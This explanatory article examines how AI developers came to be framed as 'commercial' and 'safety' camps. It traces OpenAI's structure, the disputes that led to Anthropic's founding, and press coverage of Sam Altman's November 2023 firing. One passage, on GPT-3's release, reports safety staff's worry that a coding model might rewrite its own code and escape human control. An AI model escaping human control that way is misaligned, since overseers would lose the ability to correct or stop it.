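# Commercial versus safety: how AI companies came to be described as two camps, and what that leaves out

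## What the two camps are supposed to be

The two-camp story divides AI developers into a commercial side and a safety side. In this story, people on the commercial side want to build products and sell them quickly. People on the safety side fear the technology and want to hold it back, and some of them expect it to cause human extinction. Insiders, reporters and forum writers have told the story since about 2019, mostly about the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It centers on two of these labs, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

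In the typical account, idealists set up a non-profit to build AI safely, but it needed money, took it from investors and turned into a business. Staff who objected left and founded a safer company, and the two have been enemies since. Each step has some basis in fact. The first problem is that "camp" can mean a group of colleagues, a company or a whole wing of the industry, and a fact about one of these is often irrelevant to the others.

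### OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Altman and Musk were its co-chairs. Brockman, previously at the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Sutskever directed research. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years.

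In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it now expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that it had created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could now hold stakes, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any returns above the cap went to the non-profit, whose board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

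According to the same announcement, OpenAI meant to focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products". In July 2019 OpenAI made Microsoft its preferred partner for commercializing the technology it developed short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that he saw no contradiction, because licence fees would fund the mission and OpenAI would refuse any licence that went against it.

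OpenAI changed its structure again in October 2025. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors, can replace them at any time, and owns 26% of the shares. Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The restructure removed the profit caps, as Transformer noted in *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, and every shareholder now has ordinary equity. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a fair deal would have left the non-profit with more than half the shares. OpenAI points to a warrant that gives the Foundation significant additional stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15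 years.

These documents clearly show the organization becoming more like an ordinary company, but they don't reliably show who belonged to which camp. Brockman and Sutskever signed both the 2015 and 2019 statements together, although later accounts usually put Sutskever on the safety side.

According to *A guide to the AI tribes*, Michel Justen's primer for new AI journalists, Anthropic was founded in 2021 by seven former senior OpenAI employees who had reportedly left because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously enough. The founders included Dario Amodei, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and became chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has kept its reputation as the careful company while becoming an enormous business. In June 2026, *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation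 at $965 billion. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put OpenAI's at $852 billion. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the Chinese business site 钛媒体, in *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, put the company's value at that day's close at about $1.27 trillion. These figures don't refute Anthropic's account of itself, since a company can be both careful and lucrative, but they make "commercial" a bad word for telling the two companies apart.

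### Effective altruism and its opponents

Much of the safety side's vocabulary and early money came from effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its central tool is expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives then counts the same as saving a thousand for certain. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, so by this arithmetic even a small chance of it outweighs most other problems. The journalist Karen Hao describes the reasoning in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. By 2018 William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was naming three priorities: global health, factory farming and existential risks. The existential risks included rogue AI, pandemics and nuclear war.

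The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. By Justen's count, it has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI since 2016. Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds, and discloses this. The movement had people at both companies. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Daniela Amodei, sat on the OpenAI non-profit's board in 2019 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. Moskovitz was a major early investor in Anthropic. Many people in the technology industry dropped the EA label after the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, another big EA donor, collapsed in November 2022, but the ideas and friendships remained.

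Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared online at about the same time. Hao's chapter describes it as largely a joke at EA's expense that became a serious belief that technological progress is good and that making it as fast as possible is a moral duty. People began to call the two groups "doomers" and "boomers".

### Three versions in the same words

One version of the split places the two camps among colleagues at the same company. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, read new reporting by Hao and Charlie Warzel as strong support for the theory that people at OpenAI disagreed deeply over whether to prioritize speed to market and commercialization or safety research and caution. Even if the theory is right, it would not show how Anthropic behaves. It would also count against calling OpenAI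 "the commercial company", because there could be no such disagreement without a strong safety side inside OpenAI. The colleagues are also hard to divide by the work they did. Hao's chapter traces several sources of OpenAI's commercial success, including code generation and the training of models on human feedback, back to safety projects.

Other facts support the version about companies. At an AI summit in India in February 2026, Narendra Modi invited the executives on stage to join hands for a photograph. *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位, reports that Altman and Dario Amodei would not, and eventually touched elbows. Reuters opened its account of the feud, *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), by suggesting that the generative AI boom might have come more slowly without it. Madhumita Murgia's *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*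 (2026), in the Financial Times, blamed the "deep schism" between the companies for a race towards ever more powerful models.

All of this is good evidence of rivalry. It conflicts with the idea that one of the two is holding the technology back, since both are racing to develop it. A quarrel between the two chief executives also doesn't show that they disagree about the danger. Both endorsed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

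The two camps are also said to divide the whole industry. The Economist, in *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*, published days after the firing, described a split across Silicon Valley between doomers, who want stricter regulation, and boomers, who play down the apocalypse and want to go faster. Some people do fit the description of boomers. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just published a manifesto that listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the terms of a "mass demoralisation campaign" against technology. But the views of Andreessen and those who agree with him don't establish what researchers at OpenAI were arguing about.

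The industry version also puts OpenAI on a different side. The Economist observed that the split followed commercial interests as well as philosophy. Doomers tended to be early leaders with plenty of money and proprietary models, while boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. By that measure, OpenAI belongs with Anthropic on the doomer side. In the version about companies, the two are on opposite sides, and in the version about colleagues, the two camps are fighting each other inside OpenAI. Hao's chapter records the same confusion among insiders. Some saw OpenAI and Anthropic as the faces of two movements, others saw OpenAI as a battleground between the movements, and many could not say where Altman's loyalties lay.

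### Framing and sorting

Framing, an idea from the study of politics and the press, helps in handling a story like this. The communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. His example is American news in the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. What a frame omits matters as much as what it includes. Entman cites an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 72% of subjects chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 people from a disease. When the experimenters described the same programme as one in which 400 would die, 22% chose it.

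The two-camp story can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and suggest a remedy, and it can do so for people with opposing views. For someone worried about AI, the problem is that dangerous products come out too early, the cause is investors' money, the objectors are the decent people, and the remedy is a board or a regulator with the power to say no. An accelerationist can keep the same two camps but reverse the moral judgment, and say that the problem is delay, the cause is panic, and the remedy is to leave developers alone. The two would argue fiercely without ever questioning the division into two camps. Entman found this pattern in coverage before the 1991 Gulf War, when the press reported a real dispute over whether to fight at once or try sanctions first but rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does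 not prove that it influenced any reader.

The other idea is sorting, the process by which separate opinions come to line up with group membership. It is easy to confuse with polarization, in which opinions themselves move to the extremes. The political scientist Morris Fiorina, in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, separates the two with an invented electorate of 300 people:

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
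|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
| After polarization alone | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| After sorting alone | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |

In the last row, the electorate has as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as it did at the start. Only their party labels have changed, yet the parties look much further apart. Fiorina argues that this is mostly what happened to American voters, with politicians and activists sorting first and the public following. Mason (2015) found that sorting had increased social polarization among Americans more than it had increased the extremity of their positions on issues, so people who agree on many issues may still get along badly. A sorted group also need not share a coherent set of views. *Partisans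 without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008), which used surveys from 1972 to 2004, found that people's views on issues lined up more and more with their party, but that their views on different issues lined up hardly more with each other.

The same could happen among AI companies. If cautious researchers moved from one lab to another and impatient ones moved the other way, each lab would grow more uniform and the two would seem to outsiders to be drifting apart, though nobody had changed their mind. This is a hypothesis for now, because the findings come from voters, and changing employer, unlike changing party, also means changing salary, shares and colleagues.

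### What to ask of the story

Some versions of the story may be more accurate than others, and each needs its own evidence: what colleagues argued about at the time, what the companies did as well as what they promised, and where people across the industry stand on particular rules.

An accurate account of two groups can still mislead if most people belong to neither, or if the groups share an assumption that outsiders reject. *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, an opinion piece on the University of Edinburgh's site, argued in the week of Altman's firing that both groups believe AGI is close, and that the division leaves out people who doubt this and worry about the harm AI already does.

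The hardest question to answer is what the story of two camps has caused, because people who repeat it may only be describing choices they would have made anyway. The story's effects can also change how accurate it is, since an engineer who moves to Anthropic because they heard it is the safety company makes the story a little truer.

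## Disputes inside OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, 2016 to 2021

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after years of quarrels with its other leaders. Some of the quarrels fit the two-camp story, in which the people who left cared about safety and the people who stayed cared about money. Others were about who would run the company, who deserved credit for its work, or whether Altman had told the truth.

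Most of the detail comes from two investigations from spring 2026. For a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of The New Yorker also had documents, including notes by Dario Amodei. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes many episodes from their 18,000-word article. Mowshowitz, who is harsh about Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but written in a way that makes things look suspicious.

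### Whom to tell about AI, 2016

In early 2016, Dario Amodei was an AI researcher at Google, living in a group house on San Francisco's Delano Avenue with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky. Brockman, who knew Daniela from Stripe, often visited, and had already tried to recruit Amodei for OpenAI's founding team. Hagey and Jin report that Brockman once argued that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers needed to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky doubted that broadcasting the boldest predictions was a good idea. Amodei said it would be better to tell the government first about sensitive topics such as the speed of progress.

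If the dispute needs a label, it was about safety, since the question was how to handle information that might do harm. In the conversation that Hagey and Jin describe, nobody proposed selling anything, and growth didn't come up. Brockman, whom the two-camp story puts on the commercial side, wanted the public to know more, while the future head of Anthropic wanted it to know less, at least at first. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, which summarizes the Journal's article, nevertheless includes a timeline that dates the start of a conflict between "safety and caution" and "growth and aggressive development" to 2016.

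Years later, Brockman came to think the argument showed a core difference between the two companies. Despite the argument, Amodei had joined OpenAI by the middle of 2016, and he and Brockman stayed up late there training AI agents to play video games.

### Layoffs and the "countries plan", 2017

One of OpenAI's early projects, Universe, aimed to train agents to play games and use computers as people do. By 2017 it was floundering. Musk, who then supplied most of the money, asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet listing every employee and what each had contributed. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs, including one who later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei watched his colleagues go one by one and thought it needlessly cruel. His objection concerned how the leaders used their power over staff, not safety.

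The next dispute did involve safety. In the autumn of 2017, an ethics and policy adviser whom Amodei had hired gave a presentation to OpenAI's leaders, suggesting that a non-profit lab could coordinate AI companies with one another and later with the US government, as a step towards an international regime for advanced AI. This gave Brockman the idea that OpenAI could raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilize the world order. Amodei thought this was tantamount to treason and considered quitting.

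Farrow and Marantz describe a more serious scheme than Hagey and Jin do. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, staff called it the "countries plan", and executives seemed to grow more excited about it. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, said Brockman wanted to "set up, basically, a prisoner's dilemma" in which each country would have to pay because it would be dangerous to be the one that had not. Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, then abandoned it after several employees talked about quitting. A staff member named Hedley thought the prospect of losing people had mattered more to Altman than the prospect of a war between great powers.

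Brockman says he was not serious. Hagey and Jin report that people at OpenAI discussed the idea only briefly, which is closer to his version. Farrow and Marantz rely on several people involved and on documents from the time, which are better evidence than anyone's recollection of how serious he was nine years ago. They also report that Altman was seeking government money that summer. He told US intelligence officials that China was running an "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI would need billions from the government to keep up. Altman says he doesn't recall putting it exactly that way.

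The countries plan is the closest OpenAI came in its first years to a plain conflict between money and safety. But OpenAI was still purely a non-profit with no product on the market, and the objection was about arming rival states. People who call OpenAI the commercial side usually mean that it sells software to the public too early, which had little to do with this objection.

### Conflicting promises about who would lead, 2018

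Musk was the next to fall out with the others. In a timeline published during its legal fight with him, OpenAI says that Musk wanted a for-profit structure in 2017 and even created a company for it. It says he left when the others refused him a majority of the equity and full control. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and told them that December to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". Musk tells the story differently. If OpenAI's version is right, the leaders already agreed in 2017 that OpenAI needed a business of some kind, and they fought over who would own it.

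Altman stepped in. According to Hagey and Jin, he and Amodei agreed that after the layoffs employees had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever as leaders. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the two would not be in charge, and Altman promised. In a later meeting about reporting lines, Brockman mentioned that Altman had told him and Sutskever they could fire Altman if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. Amodei felt this conflicted with Altman's promise, since two people who can fire the chief executive have a good deal of control over the company.

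The evidence for this second promise is unusually good because all three men confirmed it to Farrow and Marantz, though they dispute what it meant. Farrow and Marantz present it as a secret deal in which Altman got the title of chief executive in return for agreeing to step down if Brockman and Sutskever thought it necessary. Altman says he took the job only because they asked him to. Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic", and says he and Sutskever objected to it. The evidence for the promise to Amodei is weaker because Hagey and Jin don't say who told them about it.

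The dispute began over power and became one about trust. It also makes Sutskever hard to place in the two-camp story. Later accounts usually put him and Amodei on the same side, because both came to believe that Altman should not lead the development of AGI. Sutskever expressed that view in memos he wrote in 2023. But in 2018, Amodei would stay only if Sutskever did not lead. Farrow and Marantz note that the two were never close friends.

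### Control of the language project

The researcher Alec Radford laid the groundwork for OpenAI's GPT series, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Brockman wanted to join the work, but Dario Amodei, by then research director, did not want him involved at all. Daniela Amodei, whom Brockman had recruited to OpenAI, was leading the project with Radford, and she told Brockman he could not join. Brockman appealed to Altman, who asked her whether a compromise was possible. She said she would rather give up leading the project than accept Brockman on it, and Altman asked her to stay.

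At a staff meeting soon afterwards, Amodei listed many reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him. Radford was mortified that his preferences were being used in a fight between executives. Altman and Brockman reluctantly gave way. Hagey and Jin name only the reason involving Radford, so safety may have been among the others, but they describe the dispute as a fight for control between people who disliked working together.

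Amodei and his team kept the project and went on to launch GPT-2 and GPT-3, the most capable language models OpenAI had built. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the safety side wanted to hold the technology back. In *Gods and Demons*, Hao sums up Amodei's view as "accelerating AI development while throttling AI adoption". Someone who believes this can want to build the strongest model and still object to how a company sells it.

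At the time, colleagues called Amodei's group "the pandas". Amodei had worn a panda outfit to his sister's wedding to Karnofsky, which was a costume party. Hao's chapter, written after the split, calls the wider group of people worried about catastrophe OpenAI's "Safety clan". The two groups overlapped, so it is easy to mistake loyalty among the pandas, who were a circle of friends, for the beliefs that the wider group shared.

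### The Microsoft deal and the merge-and-assist clause, 2019

OpenAI's charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, contains a promise that people at the company called the merge-and-assist clause. Tech Brew explains that if another AI developer came closer to safely building AGI first, the clause would require OpenAI to stop competing with that developer and give it OpenAI's resources. The reasoning is that companies in a close race have a motive to skip tests and release systems early. If the one behind promises to help the one in front, both have less reason to rush. In 2019, when OpenAI was negotiating Microsoft's investment, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving this clause at the top.

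Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block OpenAI from any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed. Amodei then read it aloud and made another colleague confirm to Altman that it was there. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Altman replies that he doesn't remember this.

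This quarrel supports the two-camp story better than any other. Microsoft wanted a term that suited it commercially, and the term conflicted with OpenAI's written promise, which was meant to prevent a dangerous race. It is less clear how much the term weakened that promise. A veto over mergers would not obviously stop OpenAI from abandoning a race or lending a rival its researchers, so "eighty per cent" reflects how betrayed Amodei felt. The contract can show whether Microsoft had a veto, but the account of Altman's denial, which turned the dispute into a question of personal honesty, comes only from Amodei's side.

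Karnofsky, a board member, made a separate objection to the new capped-profit company, arguing that the arrangement seriously undervalued the non-profit. Notes from the time show that he voted against it. After the board's lawyer warned that a dissent might prompt people to investigate the new structure, the minutes recorded an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI says that several employees remember him abstaining, and it gave The New Yorker the minutes. His objection was about how much money a charity should receive, and it could equally apply to a charity that had nothing to do with AI.

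Most staff seem to have taken the change more calmly. In *The chaos inside OpenAI*, a 2023 Big Think interview, Hao recalled "a little bit of controversy" among people who had joined on the understanding that OpenAI was a non-profit. She said the main consequence at the time was higher pay. OpenAI had been losing researchers to Google and DeepMind, and it could now offer them shares.

### Credit, accusations and peer reviews, 2018 to 2020

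Several of the quarrels that Hagey and Jin describe were about recognition. Amodei told people that Altman underplayed his role. He was annoyed that Brockman went on a podcast to discuss the charter, though Amodei had contributed more to it. In 2018, Brockman asked him to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei got angry when he learned that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that he hadn't been invited to.

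In 2019 Amodei asked for a promotion to vice president of research. That November, Altman emailed the board to announce that Amodei would report directly to him and receive the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had promised "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in" when colleagues wanted to pursue them. That phrase suggests a real disagreement about research as well as hurt pride, although the email, as Hagey and Jin report it, doesn't identify the projects or his objections to them.

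In a conference room a few months later, Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him by getting colleagues to complain about him to the board. When they denied it, Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive. Daniela fetched the executive, who said she had no idea what he was talking about, and Altman then denied having said it. The Amodeis began shouting at him. Dario's notes, as Farrow and Marantz report them, contain much the same account and include the word "coup". Altman told Farrow and Marantz that this was not quite his recollection and that he had accused the pair only of "political behavior". The two sides disagree about how grave the accusation was and whether he took it back.

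By March 2020 relations were so bad that Altman asked the executives to write reviews of one another. Brockman wrote a long one accusing Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes so that she could get her way. He first showed it to Altman, who called it "tough but fair". Daniela rebutted it point by point, and the argument grew so fierce that Brockman offered to withdraw the review.

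On the evidence Hagey and Jin give, the reviews were about power and had become personal. They don't connect the processes with safety. The dispute could still be read as part of the two-camp story, since someone who is worried may value a process as a safeguard even if it looks like bureaucracy to a colleague in a hurry. Daniela was vice president of safety and policy by the time she left, according to Fortune (2025), but she had also managed engineers and recruiting.

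### The release of GPT-3, 2020

In June 2020, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which let other companies build the model into their own software without having a copy of it. In the Big Think interview, given shortly after Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, Hao said people had disagreed about how and when to commercialize the model, and whether to do more safety research first. She said the split with Anthropic was "exactly this disagreement".

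In her account, Altman and Brockman wanted to keep releasing models so that people would get used to them and OpenAI would have money for further research. The Amodeis wanted to adjust the model as much as possible before releasing it. The general case for early release is that institutions can adapt to a series of small changes better than to one large one, and that revenue pays for safety research. The case against is that nobody can foresee what a new model will do once strangers are using it. The main disagreement is whether the first serious problem will be small enough to fix afterwards. Both sides thought they were describing the safe way to build AGI, so calling one side "commercial" and the other "safety" means accepting the second side's description of the first.

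SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, says that safety staff also worried about how well GPT-3 wrote code, because a program that can write code might one day rewrite its own and escape human control. The guide calls Dario Amodei "the head of Safety", but his title when he left was vice president of research. It gives no indication that Amodei, who left over GPT-3, had led the work that produced it.

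The dispute over the API is the disagreement that best matches the usual account of the split, and Hao treats it as central. Hagey and Jin's article, the most detailed account of the personal quarrels, doesn't mention it. Their sources may have thought it less important than the quarrels with Brockman and Altman, or the two reporters may have concentrated on what nobody had published before.

### The 75/25 memo and the departure

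Towards the end of 2020, a group formed around Amodei to start a company, and Daniela led the exit negotiations. Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman. Neither condition would have changed what OpenAI released or when. Reporting to the board could still have had a safety purpose, since a research chief who doesn't believe what the chief executive says might reasonably want to speak to the board without going through him.

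In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a memo, paraphrased by Hagey and Jin, about two types of AI company. A "market" company, such as OpenAI, believes it will make the world better by building and selling products that benefit people, eventually including AGI. A "public-good" company conducts safety research and addresses the dangers and opportunities of AGI. Amodei wrote that the ideal was a mix of 75% public good and 25% market.

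The memo describes the two types of company that appear in later accounts of the two camps, but Amodei recommended a blend of them and did not propose to give up selling products. On his scale, OpenAI and the company he had in mind would differ in degree, and a company could move in either direction without anyone leaving it. He also described the market company more generously than later accounts do, as one whose people sincerely expect products to do good.

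The proportion is less exact than it looks, because the paraphrase leaves out what is being measured. It could be staff, spending, computing power or leaders' attention, and a company might be at 75% by one of these and 25% by another. The memo was also written when the group was already leaving. It is good evidence of how Amodei wanted to describe the difference between the two companies as he left, but weaker evidence of what had driven him to leave over the previous four years.

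Weeks later the Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues were gone, and in 2021 they announced Anthropic.

### Competing accounts of the split

Hao, Hagey and Jin, and Farrow and Marantz all report a disagreement about safety and a collapse of trust in Altman, but they weigh the two differently. Hagey and Jin accept that Anthropic's founders left over concerns about safety, but also cite wounds that "never healed" and ordinary corporate struggles over power and credit. Farrow and Marantz focus on Altman's honesty. Hao's emphasis has changed since 2023, when she explained the split as a clash over releasing GPT-3 between two major camps with "some sub-camps". In *Gods and Demons* (2025), she writes that the founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman over how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilization, and also thought he misled people.

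Hao's chapter offers a way to combine these explanations. She writes that Amodei saw Altman's lack of openness about the Microsoft deal, and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear, as behaviour that could endanger humanity, where others might have seen the usual manoeuvres of a Silicon Valley executive. If you believe that one company may soon build something that could kill everyone, the honesty of its chief executive is a safety question. This reasoning fits the merge-and-assist clause well but the podcast and the meeting with Obama poorly. And if every slight counts as a safety issue, no evidence could show that a quarrel was about anything else.

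Amodei gave two explanations for the split in his own writings. In the memo he attributed it to the kind of company OpenAI was, but in his notes he wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." If the notes are right, a different chief executive might have kept the group at OpenAI, even with Microsoft's money. Amodei was still giving this second explanation in 2026, when he told his staff on Slack that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon fitted "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". By then he also had a business reason to say it, because he was running a competitor that advertised itself as the healthier choice.

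OpenAI's side has mostly replied to particular charges: Altman doesn't remember, Brockman wasn't serious, and the minutes show an abstention. Its published timeline skips from March 2019 to March 2023, leaving out the departures. The omission is understandable in a document aimed at Musk, but as a result, most of the detail about Altman's conduct comes from the people who left. Both investigations describe the scene in the conference room, but they may rely on the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

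The claim that Altman did not take the danger seriously also needs qualifying. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity without malice, in pursuit of some other goal. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an email from May of that year in which he told Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Amodei later built a competitor to a company he distrusted, which is easier to explain by the same reasoning than by a wish to hold the technology back. Altman may have changed his mind by 2020, or never have meant it, as some of his critics believe, but the two men did not start from opposite views of what AI could do.

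Not everyone who worked on safety sided with the Amodeis. OpenAI hired the engineer chelseavoss in 2019 to work directly on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Four years later, chelseavoss (2023) wrote that Altman and Brockman had earned the engineer's trust "over and over and over again" in that time. The post was partly a show of loyalty, written in the days after the board fired Altman, when hundreds of employees were campaigning for his return. But it is also the judgment of someone who did safety work under the same two men and stayed. Hao's chapter records that as more people took up AI safety in 2021 and 2022, some joined Anthropic and others refilled OpenAI's "Safety clan."

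## How the press explained the firing of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023, and by the following Wednesday he was chief executive again. The directors said he had not been candid with them, but gave no examples. Within three days, much of the press had explained the firing as a clash between safety and commerce, relying mostly on unnamed sources. Later evidence, some of it given under oath, points mainly to a loss of trust in Altman. But several of the complaints about his honesty concerned safety reviews, so the first explanation was not entirely wrong.

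### Six days in November

Six people sat on the board that Friday. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Other directors had left and nobody had replaced them, so the three independents needed only Sutskever's vote for a majority.

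At noon in San Francisco, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, the chairman. In Brockman's account, relayed by Vice, Sutskever told Altman he was fired. Nineteen minutes later, Sutskever asked Brockman to join a call and told him that he was off the board but still "vital to the company". Brockman quit that day. OpenAI (2023) announced that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but cited no incident. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, she had known of the firing since Thursday night, while Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, got one minute's warning.

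At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever answered the charge that the firing was a coup. He said it was the board "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", which was to build AGI that benefits everyone. The reporter Benj Edwards, quoted in Tsai (2023), wrote that by Friday night, less than a day after the firing, reports were attributing it to Sutskever's concerns about "safety and speed".

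On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the decision to fire Altman was not a response to malfeasance or to "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) quoted the memo, which the Washington Post had obtained. But several paragraphs earlier, the article said the struggle "revolved around" Altman's commercial push and Sutskever's worries about safety, citing "people familiar with the matter". It added that questions remained about what had prompted the decision.

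Kara Swisher, a technology journalist at New York Magazine, posted much the same explanation on X. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* quoted her describing "profit versus nonprofit" factions, one of them "dedicated to more safety and caution". The quoted lines don't include her source.

Executives and investors spent Sunday trying to get Altman back. He came to the office and posted a photograph of himself with a visitor's badge. The directors let two deadlines for their resignation pass, and that night they defended the firing in a memo to staff, which The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) quoted. They wrote that Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but again they described no incident. They also replaced Murati, who had been planning to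 rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever told staff Altman would not be coming back.

In an Atlantic article published the same weekend, Hao and Warzel wrote that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 had widened "already present ideological rifts" at OpenAI. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) quoted that line and one of their unnamed sources, who said that OpenAI could no longer present itself as an "idealistic research lab" once ChatGPT took off. Their reporting was evidence of a long disagreement, but only indirect evidence of why four directors fired Altman that Friday. Willison nevertheless took it as strong support for the safety-against-speed theory.

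By Monday morning, Shear had posted a statement, which Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) reprinted. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman "over any specific disagreement on safety". Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, and signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign, including himself.

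The Economist called the reasons for the firing "unclear" and cited "rumours" that they included Altman's side projects and fears that he was expanding too fast to consider safety. A few paragraphs later, it presented the events as "the most dramatic manifestation yet" of the divide between doomers and boomers. MacLellan's *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (2023), in Fortune, said that nobody had verified the precise reasons, then gave "one leading theory", that the board thought Altman was making money from the technology before the right guardrails were in place. A headline on Lichtenberg and Ivanova's *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (2023) had already used "leading theory" on Saturday.

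On Tuesday the New York Times reported that Altman had tried to push Toner off the board before the firing. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* thought this explained everything, and saw the firing as the result of a fight over control of the board. In the commenter's account, the board was evenly split, so neither side could appoint new directors. Removing Toner would have let Altman fill the empty seats with people of his choice, but he had misjudged Sutskever, and his opponents briefly had the votes to fire him.

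Late that night the two sides agreed that Altman would return, but that he and Brockman would stay off the board. D'Angelo kept his seat, and two new members joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. They agreed to commission an investigation. Fortune (2023) reported that Shear, who was about to lose his job after 72 hours, called the deal the path that "maximized safety".

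Reuters then suggested another cause, a research advance known as Q* that had supposedly alarmed some staff. A person familiar with the negotiations told Semafor that the directors never received the letter about Q* that some outlets had described, and were not worried about the pace of progress. Another person said managers kept telling staff that the dispute was not over AI safety, "but we haven't been told what that is".

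### Why more than 700 people signed the letter

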